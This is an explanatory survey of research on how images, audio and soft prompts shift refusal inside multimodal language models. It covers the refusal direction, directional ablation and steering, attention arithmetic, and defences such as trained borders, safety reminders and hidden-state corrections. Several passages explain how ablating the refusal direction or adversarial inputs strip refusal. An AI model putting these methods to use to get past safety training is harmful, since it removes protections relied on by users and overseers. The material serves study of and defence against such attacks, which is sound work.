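# How images, audio and soft prompts change refusal inside language models

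## How non-text inputs enter a language model and how refusal is represented

A multimodal language model takes in images or audio along with text and replies in text. Most are built on an ordinary text model, called the language backbone. Developers train the backbone on a large amount of text, teach it to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, and attach components that let it accept images or audio. Unsafe multimodal examples are harder to collect than unsafe text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini observe in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) that the finished model therefore typically inherits its safety from the backbone and gets little safety training of its own.

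How well the inheritance holds varies from model to model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a test of ten vision-language models (VLMs) on openly harmful requests, with and without an image. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of the requests in every condition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of them as plain text but only 76.9% when a harmful image was added. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with an image, rising from 85.6% with text alone to between 88% and 99% with any image, even a blank one. The wording of the requests stayed the same, so the change must come from what the image does to the model's internal computation. The developers have published these models' weights, so researchers can record and alter that computation.

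### From a photograph to a row of vectors

Suppose a user sends a photograph and a typed question about it. A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

No such table exists for photographs. LLaVA-1.5 instead uses an encoder, the image half of a network named CLIP that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder treats a picture of 336 by 336 pixels as a grid of 24 by 24 cells and produces one vector per cell, 576 in all. The backbone cannot use these vectors as they stand, so a projector, a network of only two layers, converts each of them into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model then places the results in a row with the word vectors. Kim, Ranjan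 and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, write the sequence in this order:

(system text, image vectors, user text), where image vectors = projector(encoder(image))

The system text holds the developer's standing instructions. The same layers then process every vector in the row, whatever its origin. Image vectors usually make up most of the row. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) reports 256 per image for Gemma 3 4B and about 265 for Qwen3-VL-8B, while a short question may be twenty tokens.

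Audio enters the model in much the same way. In the model that *Voxtral* (2025) describes, an encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper produces 50 vectors per second of audio, and a projector, here called an adapter, reduces this to 12.5 per second. The model pads every recording to a multiple of 30 seconds, so even a brief spoken request takes up 375 positions.

Newer designs depart from this scheme in ways that affect how to trace an image's influence. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL uses extra projectors to add features from three levels of the encoder directly to the backbone's internal states in its first three layers. Most models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) keep separate encoders, with a budget of 70 to 1,120 vectors per image, but the 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026)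 lists that version and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large open models to project raw patches of pixels and snippets of sound straight into the input space. Google trained the 12B model from scratch in this form, instead of following the usual approach of adding other inputs to a finished text model.

Models also differ in how much their backbone changes when a new input type is added. Training normally starts by updating only the projector's weights as the model learns to predict image captions. LLaVA's developers then trained the backbone too, on questions and answers about images. Qwen3-VL's developers went much further and trained all parts together on roughly two trillion tokens of mixed material. The survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) reports that the backbone in audio models usually stays frozen or is lightly adjusted.

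### Why these vectors need not resemble words

A vocabulary is a finite list of points in a space of thousands of dimensions. With text input, the backbone's first layer receives only points from that list. A projector can output any point in the space, and its training rewards good captions but does not separately reward outputs close to a word's point.

Kim and colleagues trained a LLaVA-type model and measured the cosine similarity between each image vector entering the backbone and its nearest word vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For most patches the best match scored about 0.1, and the matching "words" were often scraps of computer code. At the backbone's output, the same positions often yielded fitting words, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat. They concluded that the backbone gradually moves image vectors closer to text.

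Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, suspected that plain word vectors were the wrong reference for interpreting image states. They instead compared image states with the states that words take on inside whole sentences, drawn from about three million captions. On average across 15 models and all layers, 68% of image states had an interpretable match, compared with 32% using plain word vectors. GPT-5 judged the matches and agreed substantially with human annotators on a sample of about a thousand cases. Even at the input, image vectors looked most like word states from the middle layers of the backbone, roughly layers 8 to 16. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) supports this with evidence from vector lengths, and also reports that some image vectors are almost identical for every picture.

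An image vector can be unlike any word, and sit apart from text in general, yet still carry meaning that the backbone can use. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) found that language models process both text and non-text inputs even though their internal representations of the two are very different. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that, in the standard design, the two occupy separate narrow regions through the middle layers and merge only towards the end.

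A soft prompt also enters the model as vectors alongside the embedded text, but it needs no image or encoder. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced the technique in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* as a way to adapt a large model to a task. They froze the model, put p new vectors in front of the n vectors of embedded text, and trained only the new vectors to make the model give the desired answers. The model therefore receives p + n vectors. For their largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable parameters. When they looked up the words nearest to the trained vectors, they found traces of the words they had used as starting values but could interpret little else. A soft prompt is not limited to the vectors that an image encoder and projector can output. This makes it a useful extreme case, because any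 effect it has on refusal does not depend on depicting anything.

### Layers, attention and the last position

Once the row of vectors is complete, the backbone works through it layer by layer: 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The vector that a position holds after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

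new state = old state + layer's update

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so a component that one layer contributes stays until another layer cancels it. This is why it makes sense to look for a lasting signal along a fixed direction.

Each layer has two parts. One, a small feed-forward network, works on every position separately. The other is attention, the only part that moves information between positions. It computes a query and a key from every hidden state and scores how well position i's query fits position j's key. These scores become weights:

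weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The dimension of the vectors is d, and the sum runs over all positions that position i can attend to. The weights for position i add up to 1, so it receives a weighted average of the information from those positions.

In most language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the image comes before the typed question, as it does in the standard input formats of the three models that Kitano and colleagues studied, the image's hidden states are the same whether the question is innocent or dangerous. Any judgement that depends on both the image and the question therefore has to form at the question's positions or later.

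The last position in the input matters most for refusal. A chat model's input ends with a fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the state at this last position, which can incorporate information from everything before it. That word largely determines whether the model refuses or answers. D'Incà and colleagues, like many others, take their measurements at this position.

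### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked what distinguishes the hidden states of refused requests, and whether the difference actually controls refusal. They worked with text models only. For each model they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the hidden states at a given layer and at a position after the end of the request, and subtracted one average from the other:

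r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The second line scales the vector to length 1, so r̂ carries only the direction. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

Two operations on a hidden state h follow from this vector. The first is addition, the basic form of steering:

h′ = h + λr

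The number λ sets the strength. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, stress the cost of using it indiscriminately: the same push that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones, which is over-refusal. The other operation, directional ablation, removes whatever part of the state lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

To illustrate these formulas, suppose each state has only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce the states (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of any state with r̂ gives its refusal reading, which is 7.8 for the harmful average and 2.8 for the harmless one. Suppose the model refuses when the reading is above the midpoint, 5.3.

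Adding r to the harmless state (3, 1) gives (6, 5). This raises its component along r from 2.6 to 7.6, and the model now refuses a harmless request. The harmful state (4, 5) has a component of 6.4. Ablation subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.16, −0.12), whose component is exactly 0. That is lower than for either harmless request, because ablation removes the component entirely rather than reducing it to a typical harmless value.

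Adding an image to the harmful request changes the state, and the modality-induced shift is the state with the image minus the state without it. A shift of (4, −3) has length 5 and moves the state to (8, 2), but the reading stays at 6.4 because the shift is at right angles to r. A shift of (−1.5, −2) is only half as long, yet it moves the state to (2.5, 3), where the reading is 3.9 and the refusal disappears. We can therefore tell little about refusal from the length of the shift alone. The example also makes the method look a little better than it is, because (8, 2) is far from all four requests that defined r, and the later layers of a real network might not treat it as they treat (4, 5).

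Arditi and colleagues tested their directions on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. When they ablated the direction at every layer and position, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, which were also tested in a set of 100. Most scores on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic barely changed after ablation, so it had not simply broken the models. Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to popular falsehoods.

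This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing one component changed the behaviour in both directions. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the component's meaning is less clear, and the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does when someone adds or removes it. Later work reviewed in *Minionese* (2026) separates a signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal and finds families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering with any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

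### Three explanations and the tests that bear on them

An image or a soft prompt can change the hidden state's component along r at the last position. One explanation is that it pushes hidden states out of the range that safety training covered. The backbone learned to refuse from text, and its refusal mechanism works on the kinds of state that text produces. Image states can be familiar to a model and still fall outside this range. A model like Qwen3-VL has processed an enormous number of images, but it may have seen few examples in which an image should lead to a refusal.

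Another explanation is that the model recognises the harm but fails to act on it because the added input suppresses the refusal signal. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs one unsafe image with two wordings of the same intent, one openly harmful and one benign in tone. In a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two inputs lay close together on an axis for general meaning but clearly apart on the refusal axis. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because closeness on the meaning axis does not establish that the model recognised the harm in both cases.

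The remaining explanation is a failure of attention. The attention weights from one position add up to 1, so several hundred image positions may draw weight away from the words that make a request harmful. If the words are harmless and the hazard is in the image, attention may fail to carry information about the hazard to the last position.

Researchers have three main tests. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from hidden states. An attention knockout prevents chosen positions from reading others, for instance the last position from reading the image. A steering test adds the refusal direction and checks which requests the model then refuses. The explanations lead to different expectations:

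| Explanation | Probe for harm, trained on text | Knockout of the image | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| States out of range | Makes errors once an image is present, even a blank one | Restores refusal, whatever the image shows | Works unreliably until one subtracts the average shift |
| Refusal signal suppressed | Still detects harm, while the refusal reading drops | Restores refusal and leaves the harm reading about the same | Restores refusal of harmful requests at a strength that spares most harmless ones |
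| Attention altered | Detects harm where the hazard stands, misses it at the last position | Restores refusal if the image drew attention away; does little if the hazard is in the image | Raises refusal of harmful and harmless requests alike |

If an image caused the loss of refusal, cutting off the image will often restore refusal under any of the three accounts, so the result in the knockout column mostly confirms that the image was responsible. A knockout helps distinguish the accounts when researchers cut one path at a time and also track the harm reading. A successful steering test has a similar weakness, because a large enough push along r will produce refusals no matter what went wrong. Steering is more informative if researchers measure whether it separates harmful from harmless requests. If the model refuses harmless requests just as often, the push has only lowered the refusal threshold.

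A probe may detect harmfulness in a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use that information. A probe may also fail because the state differs from its training examples, even though the information is still there. Training a new probe on requests with images helps determine whether the information is missing. If the new probe succeeds where the text-trained one failed, the information survived and only its location changed.

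The three explanations can all be true, because they concern neighbouring steps of one computation. An unusual hidden state yields unusual queries and keys, these change the attention weights, and the weights determine what reaches the last position, including the component along the refusal direction r. Arditi and colleagues saw two of these steps change together in a small text-only chat model. Adversarial text that stopped the model from refusing lowered the component along r. At the same time, the attention heads (parallel units within a layer) that normally contribute most to that component shifted their weight from the request to the added text. The importance of each explanation may well differ between models. A full account would also have to explain increases in refusal, since even a blank image raised the refusal rate in Qwen3-VL-2B.

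## Soft prompts and the arithmetic of attention

Soft prompts and image vectors both influence a typed request through attention. For a single attention head, a short derivation gives the exact size and direction of the effect.

### One head, with and without added vectors

Take the last position of the input, with its query q in a given head, and write sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d for the score of position j. Each position also has a value vⱼ, which is the vector it passes on when it receives attention. If the input holds only text positions T, the head's output is a weighted average of their values:

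o_T = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Z_T, where Z_T = Σ exp(sⱼ), both sums over T

Now add a set of vectors N. They have their own total, Z_N, and on their own would give an average o_N. The combined output is

o = (Z_T o_T + Z_N o_N) / (Z_T + Z_N)

Let α = Z_N / (Z_T + Z_N), which is the share of attention that goes to the added vectors. Then

o = (1 − α) o_T + α o_N

shift = o − o_T = α (o_N − o_T)

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived this for prefix-tuning, which is related to soft prompting but inserts learned vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) gives the same result for soft prompts. The algebra doesn't depend on where N came from, so it also covers image and audio vectors.

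The number of positions an input fills is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose an image supplies 576 vectors with a score of 0 each, and the request has 30 words with a score of 4 each. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(4) ≈ 54.6, Z_N is 576 and Z_T is about 1,638, which makes α about 0.26. The image fills 95% of the positions but gets only about a quarter of the attention. If the words scored 2 instead of 4, α would be 0.72. With the words back at 4, a soft prompt of four vectors in place of the image would also get about 26% of the attention if each vector scored about 5, and 98% if each scored 10.

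The model multiplies a head's output by a fixed matrix before adding it to the residual stream. This step is linear, so the same formula holds for the component along the refusal direction. Suppose the text alone contributes a = 2 along that direction, and α is 0.26. If the added vectors are unrelated to refusal (b = 0), the component falls to 1.48 because they take attention from the words. It falls to 0.44 if b = −4 and rises to 2.78 if b = 5. At the level of one head, an increase in refusal like the one a blank image caused in Qwen3-VL-2B therefore requires only that b be larger than a. An attention knockout of the image sets α to zero, which removes the direct effect whether it raised or lowered the component.

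The identity is exact only while the query and the text's keys and values stay the same. In the first layer they do, because the text positions still hold plain word vectors. From the second layer on, any words that come after the added vectors have already read them, and their states have changed. The text's own average is then some new vector o_T′, and the full change has two parts:

o − o_T = (o_T′ − o_T) + α (o_N − o_T′)

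The first part is an indirect effect through the words, which the derivation does not bound. The second is the direct effect, as before. In a model with 32 layers, the indirect effect could easily be larger than the direct one. If the added vectors come after the text, the text's keys and values stay fixed at every layer, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, but the query at the last position still changes.

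### What a learned prefix can and cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, used this algebra to ask how much control a prefix gives over a frozen model. A prefix adds a term to the denominator of every attention weight on the text but doesn't change the numerators. All those weights shrink by the same factor, 1 − α, so if a head gave one word three times the weight of another without the prefix, it still does with it.

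A one-vector prefix also pushes the head's output towards the same point for every request, and the request affects only how far the output moves. Longer prefixes could in principle push in more directions. But in the cases Petrov and colleagues examined, the input hardly changed how attention was split among the prefix positions, so most of those extra directions went unused.

They tested the consequences on small transformers. One model, with a single layer and a single head, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of the sequences right. Retraining all its weights on descending order gave 85%. Training a prefix for the same task gave 0%, because descending order requires the head to attend to large numbers first, and a prefix cannot reorder what the head attends to. A second model was trained on four tasks equally often, with no indication of which one to perform, and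 got about 25% on each. Adding a prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%, because the model already had the skills and the prefix selected one.

A safety-trained chat model can already both refuse and answer, so a prefix that can only select among existing skills is enough to make it refuse more or less often. Petrov and colleagues similarly conclude from the success of adversarial prompts that current alignment methods mask undesirable skills rather than remove them.

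Free vectors can also produce outputs that words do not. When the same researchers gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as the sole input, they got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single free vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and their search was not exhaustive.

It is less clear how far the limits extend to large models. The constraint on relative attention holds within one layer, but the prefix also changes the states that the next layer reads, and so changes that layer's attention pattern, although in a more restricted way than retraining can. The proofs may not apply to soft prompts placed after the text, and most of the experiments used toy problems. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian argument to reach the compatible view that prompting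 has some fundamental limits that only changing the weights can overcome. By contrast, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), a second paper by the Oxford group, argues that prompting is in principle far more powerful than the sorting experiments suggest.

### Moving every request, or only the harmful ones

A safety prompt is useful if it raises refusal of harmful requests and spares harmless ones. The mixing formula shows why this is hard for a fixed set of vectors. In another invented example, a harmful request gives a head a refusal component of 2 and a harmless one gives 0. If the added vectors have b = 5 and α is 0.26 for both requests, the components become 2.78 and 1.30. Both requests move towards refusal, but the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.48, a factor of 1 − α. For the gap to widen within this head, the added vectors must receive a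 larger share of attention on the harmful request than on the harmless one; otherwise any widening has to come from later layers. With shares of 50% and 5%, for example, the components would be 3.5 and 0.25.

Ordinary safety prompts written in words seem to behave much like the equal-share case. In early 2024, Zheng, Yin and colleagues examined eight text-only chat models from 2023, including Llama 2, in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of questions around the same verb, one harmful and one harmless, so that the models couldn't tell the two groups apart by format or length. They then recorded the hidden state at the last position in the top layer, with and without each of three safety prompts.

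Harmful and harmless questions were easy to separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. The prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually with a component towards higher refusal. Llama 2's official safety prompt lowered the refusal threshold. It cut harmful compliance in the model Orca 2 from 54% to 2%, and in Llama 2 itself, which already refused every harmful question, it raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. The easy separation counts against the idea that these models failed to refuse because they could not recognise harm, at least for plainly worded questions.

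Zheng and colleagues next turned the safety prompt into a soft prompt and trained it on the hidden states. The soft prompt started as the word vectors of the written prompt, and the model stayed frozen. Before training, they reduced each hidden state to four dimensions and fitted a refusal direction there, using how often the model had refused each question. Training then moved the hidden states of harmful questions along this direction and those of harmless questions the opposite way, relative to where the written prompt had put them. Two further loss terms preserved the separation between harmful and harmless questions and discouraged changes in the other dimensions.

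Averaged over the eight models, compliance with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a separate benchmark, fell from 10.3% with the written prompt to 1.4% with the trained one. Refusals of held-out harmless questions also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%. The trained prompt therefore helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just shifting their refusal threshold, although the harmless questions came from the same generator as the training set. With a soft prompt trained in the usual way, on the text of desired replies, compliance on AdvBench was 6.8% and the quality of ordinary answers fell.

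Removing the refusal term from the training objective raised compliance on AdvBench back to 10.0%, even though training still rewarded the model for separating harmful questions from harmless ones. Removing the term for recognising harm instead left compliance low, at 0.5%. Better separation alone therefore did not produce refusals, and training had to strengthen the link from recognition to refusal. The trained vectors changed refusal a good deal while staying very close to their starting points. In 18 of 24 cases, the nearest words were exactly those of the written prompt.

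### Later soft prompts, with and without images

Several groups have since built on the idea of training added inputs against hidden states. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the added vectors vary with the request. A small network takes the user's text and rewrites the vectors of the system prompt before the frozen model receives them. This means o_N can depend on the request, which removes the main obstacle to widening the gap. Part of the training objective rewards hidden states that a linear classifier can sort into harmful and harmless. Across five text models, the largest reported gains were 80% in refusal of harmful requests and 90% in compliance with safe ones.

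*DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a 30-pixel-wide border around a slightly shrunken copy of the user's image. Unlike a soft prompt, the border has to pass through the encoder and projector. The training signal is a direction in a middle layer, computed like the refusal direction but from requests with images, 470 of them malicious ones that the model refuses and 470 benign. Training pushes malicious requests up this direction only until they pass the malicious average, and benign requests down it only until they fall below the benign average. An earlier version without these limits badly damaged the model's usefulness.

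They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on FigStep, a benchmark that puts the harmful request into the picture as typed text:

| Defence | Malicious requests resisted on FigStep |
|---|---|
| None | 43.0% |
| Written safety prompt | 44.2% |
| Written prompt and border, trained on replies only | 67.0% |
| Written prompt and border, trained on hidden states and replies | 84.2% |

The written prompt barely helped here, and training on hidden states added 17 points to the border's result. The score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, fell from 1,818 to 1,602. The written prompt alone lowered it to 1,538, so the border does not seem to be the main cause of the drop. The usefulness scores do not count refusals of harmless requests separately, so there is some doubt about how much of the gain comes from telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

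Zhang and colleagues also edited the hidden states directly. Raising low readings to the malicious average increased resistance on FigStep from 43.0% to 70.4%, and lowering high readings reduced it to 38.6%. The direction therefore affects refusal when an image is present, although this check used only malicious requests. The trained border transferred poorly to three other models, where it added between 0.6 and 3 percentage points on FigStep to what the written prompt already achieved. This gives little support to the paper's claim of cross-model generalisation.

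In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) observe that vision-language models under attack often begin to comply and then point out the danger near the end of their reply. They infer that the models still detect harm, but that this affects the reply too late. They train four vectors to insert into the reply as the model generates it. Every 16 tokens, a classifier reads the hidden state, and if it detects harm with enough confidence, the system inserts the vectors.

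Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed 94% of the time against images optimised to defeat refusal. An ordinary soft prompt in front of the input reduced this to 62%, and the inserted vectors reduced it to under 4%. On benchmarks without such images, the two defences had similar failure rates, 3.9% and 3.2%. Refusals of benign requests rose from 0.5% to 1.8% with the inserted vectors and to 3.2% with the ordinary soft prompt. The two methods differ in their training objective and in the use of a classifier as well as in timing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. Vectors inserted late also come after the text, and the proofs of Petrov and colleagues need not apply to vectors in that position.

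More recently, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes adding a learned direction at a middle layer instead of at the input. The direction is trained to strongly affect the later, refusal-related layers when a request is unsafe and to have little effect on them otherwise. The method is motivated by the finding that these layers give too little weight to visual signs of danger.

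### Text attacks and the refusal component

Researchers have also defeated refusal in open-weight models with unconstrained input vectors, which Sharma and colleagues consider a harder test of safety than altered text. But the best-known evidence of how attacks affect the refusal direction comes from altered text. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, studied four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The attacks reword requests using automated search, another model or human-written templates. For each attack, they averaged the change in hidden state over the requests where it succeeded. In all three models, these average changes pointed against the refusal direction much more than chance would predict, except in the earliest layers.

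They then reran the attacked requests with the component along the refusal direction reset to its average for the unmodified requests, and the attacks largely stopped working. Like any steering test, this alone would be weak evidence about the cause, but together with the measured shifts it is fairly good evidence that lowering this component is an important part of how the four attacks succeed.

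The study's only continuous attack changes hidden states rather than input vectors. It is a version of directional ablation that sets the refusal component to its average over harmless requests. Yu and colleagues avoided setting it to zero because that had degraded the models in early trials, possibly by producing states outside the normal range. During training, they applied a simplified form of this ablation so that the model had to learn to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal component was missing from its hidden states.

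The success rate of the ablation attack fell from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama 3 and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma. Text attacks mostly became less effective too. Compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous changed little in these two models and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% in Mistral. The study also tested a training method that exposes the model to perturbed input vectors. Ablation still succeeded against models trained that way between 36.5% and 67.2% of the time, so robustness at the input did not carry over fully to the hidden states. The study did not test whether robustness in the hidden states carries over to input vectors, because none of the attacks on the newly trained models optimised those vectors.

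Some text attacks still succeeded, and several of these led Llama 3 to answer in Italian or in a colloquial English quite unlike the instructions used to compute the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied requests, which would make sense if a direction measured on one range of hidden states is less reliable outside it.

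## Comparing hidden states with and without an image

Three studies use the modality-induced shift, the hidden state with an image minus the state for a text-only version, to explain why models stop refusing. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to the whole shift, because it moves the state outside the range that the backbone learned from text. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it only to the part of the shift that points from harmful towards harmless. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that non-text inputs move the states of harmful and harmless requests closer together along the refusal direction. Each study also proposes a correction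 that edits hidden states while the model runs.

### Choosing the text-only version

The shift depends on what takes the image's place. Liu and colleagues could simply leave the image out, because their requests are harmful in words alone. They used 1,110 requests from VLSafe, a dataset that pairs openly harmful questions with ordinary photographs, and 330 prompts that internet users had written to get round refusals, to which they added photographs. They ran each request with its photograph, with a blank image, with the photograph under random noise, with a written caption instead, and with nothing added. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, all built from a CLIP encoder and a Vicuna backbone. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged which replies were unsafe:

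| Model and requests | Photograph | Blank image | Noise | Caption | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 61.5% | 56.9% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 31.8% | 38.5% | 32.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 57.1% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, user-written prompts | 21.5% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 4.9% | 12.7% |

The harmful words are the same across each row, and a blank image raises unsafe replies about as much as a photograph does, so the content of the pictures cannot explain most of the rise. In the last row, a caption cut unsafe replies from 12.7% to 4.9%, so the size of the photograph's effect depends on the baseline. It is about 9 percentage points compared with the bare prompt and about 17 compared with the captioned one.

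Zou and colleagues could not leave the image out, because their requests make no sense without it. The harmful requests come from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark in which the typed question is innocuous and the harmful content is in the image. Their example pairs a question about how to make "this product" with a picture of a bomb. They took 160 requests from eight categories of plainly harmful content and gave each one three kinds of image: a generated picture, the harmful phrase as typed text, and a picture with typed text below it. They prepared 160 harmless requests in the same three forms, taken from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, which is part of LLaVA's training data.

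To make the text-only version, they gave the model the question and the image, asked it to describe the image with the question in mind, and replaced the image with that description. The two versions should mean roughly the same thing, but only the text-only version states the hazard in words.

Guo and colleagues also compare text with non-text inputs of equivalent meaning, and their benchmarks include audio as well as images.

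### Where the states move

Liu and colleagues took the top layer's hidden state at the last position and reduced it to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The text and image versions formed two clearly separated groups in all three models and on both datasets. They concluded that an image moves the state away from the distribution for which the backbone was optimised, and that safety behaviour learned on text does not carry over.

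The plots support the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. Every request in both datasets was harmful, so the plots cannot show whether harmful and harmless requests became harder to tell apart. In addition, principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variation, which may be at right angles to the refusal direction.

Zou and colleagues therefore asked which way the states move. They defined a safety axis at each layer from text-only requests:

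s = mean(harmless) − mean(harmful)

This is the refusal direction r with the sign reversed, so moving along s makes a request look more harmless.

Zou and colleagues also trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained on text-only requests was right about 90% of the time on new text-only requests, but about 60% of the time on requests with images. When requests included images, the probe classified about 95% of the harmless ones and about 70% of the harmful ones as safe. The researchers call this misclassification of harmful requests "safety perception distortion".

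A new probe trained on requests with images reached only about 65%. This suggests that much of the information about harm was missing from the last position, at least in a form that a linear classifier can read. The evidence is weak, though, because the probe was trained on only 128 harmful requests, each in three versions, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. It does not rule out the other explanation, that the models still recognised the harm. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, so the text-trained probe may partly have learned to distinguish the datasets by topic or style. Zheng and colleagues' matched pairs of questions avoid this problem.

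Zou and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the average shift and the safety axis. It was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. They took this to suggest that a stronger shift towards safety makes a model more likely to comply. But they had already sorted the requests by outcome, which the state at the last position largely determines. If the safety axis tracks refusal at all, answered requests will tend to lie further along it, whatever caused the model to answer them.

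Their comparison with a blank image is more useful. They added the blank image to the text-only version, leaving the question and caption unchanged. The shift still pointed partly along s, which is evidence that the mere presence of an image can move these models' states towards the safe side.

Results differ in other models. D'Incà and colleagues found that harmless inputs with images lean towards refusal in Gemma 3, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a blank image makes some models stricter and others looser. We should therefore not expect images to cause the move towards safety in every model.

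### A move or a squeeze

An image can disrupt refusal by moving all requests in the same direction or by bringing harmful and harmless ones closer together. Suppose that with text alone, harmful requests have an average refusal reading of 8, harmless ones average 3, and the model refuses above 5.5. If an image lowers every reading by 4, the averages become 4 and −1. The model now answers nearly everything, but the gap is still 5, and adding 4 to every reading restores the original refusals. If the averages instead become 4.5 and 3.5, the gap is only 1. Individual requests vary around their group's average, so the groups overlap and no threshold separates them well.

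Guo and colleagues report this kind of compression. They use a refusal direction aligned with text and a drift direction, along which a non-text input moves the states. Their measure, conditional refusal separability, is how much usable separation between harmful and harmless inputs remains along the refusal direction. When drift was stronger, separability was consistently weaker and attacks succeeded more often. They call this failure Safety Geometry Collapse.

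The probe results of Zou and colleagues also seem to involve compression. As a rough check, suppose that probe readings follow bell curves and that the text-trained probe classified 90% of both harmful and harmless text requests correctly. If an image moved all states equally, far enough to leave only 5% of harmless requests on the harmful side, about 82% of harmful requests would still be there. The observed figure was about 30%, so the harmful requests must have moved further towards the safe side than the harmless ones.

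A correction that adds the same amount to every reading can undo a uniform shift, but it cannot widen a gap between readings at the layer where it is applied.

### Three corrections

Liu and colleagues call their correction CMRM, for Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation. They assume that the observed state is an ideal state h\*, which contains the picture's content but stays within the range of text, plus some multiple α of the shift that a meaningless image causes:

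h(image) = h\* + α [h(blank) − h(text)]

Rearranging this gives the correction:

h\* = h(image) − α [h(blank) − h(text)]

A blank image has no content, so subtracting its shift should remove the effect of having any image and keep the effect of what the photograph shows. The form above matches this stated purpose, but elsewhere the paper prints the correction with the opposite sign, which would push states further from text.

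CMRM has two versions. The sample-level version computes the shift separately for each request. The dataset-level version computes the shifts for a set of example requests and uses their first principal component for all new requests. This component may not be the right vector, because standard principal component analysis subtracts the average first. The first component therefore describes how the shifts vary between requests and need not point along the shift they have in common.

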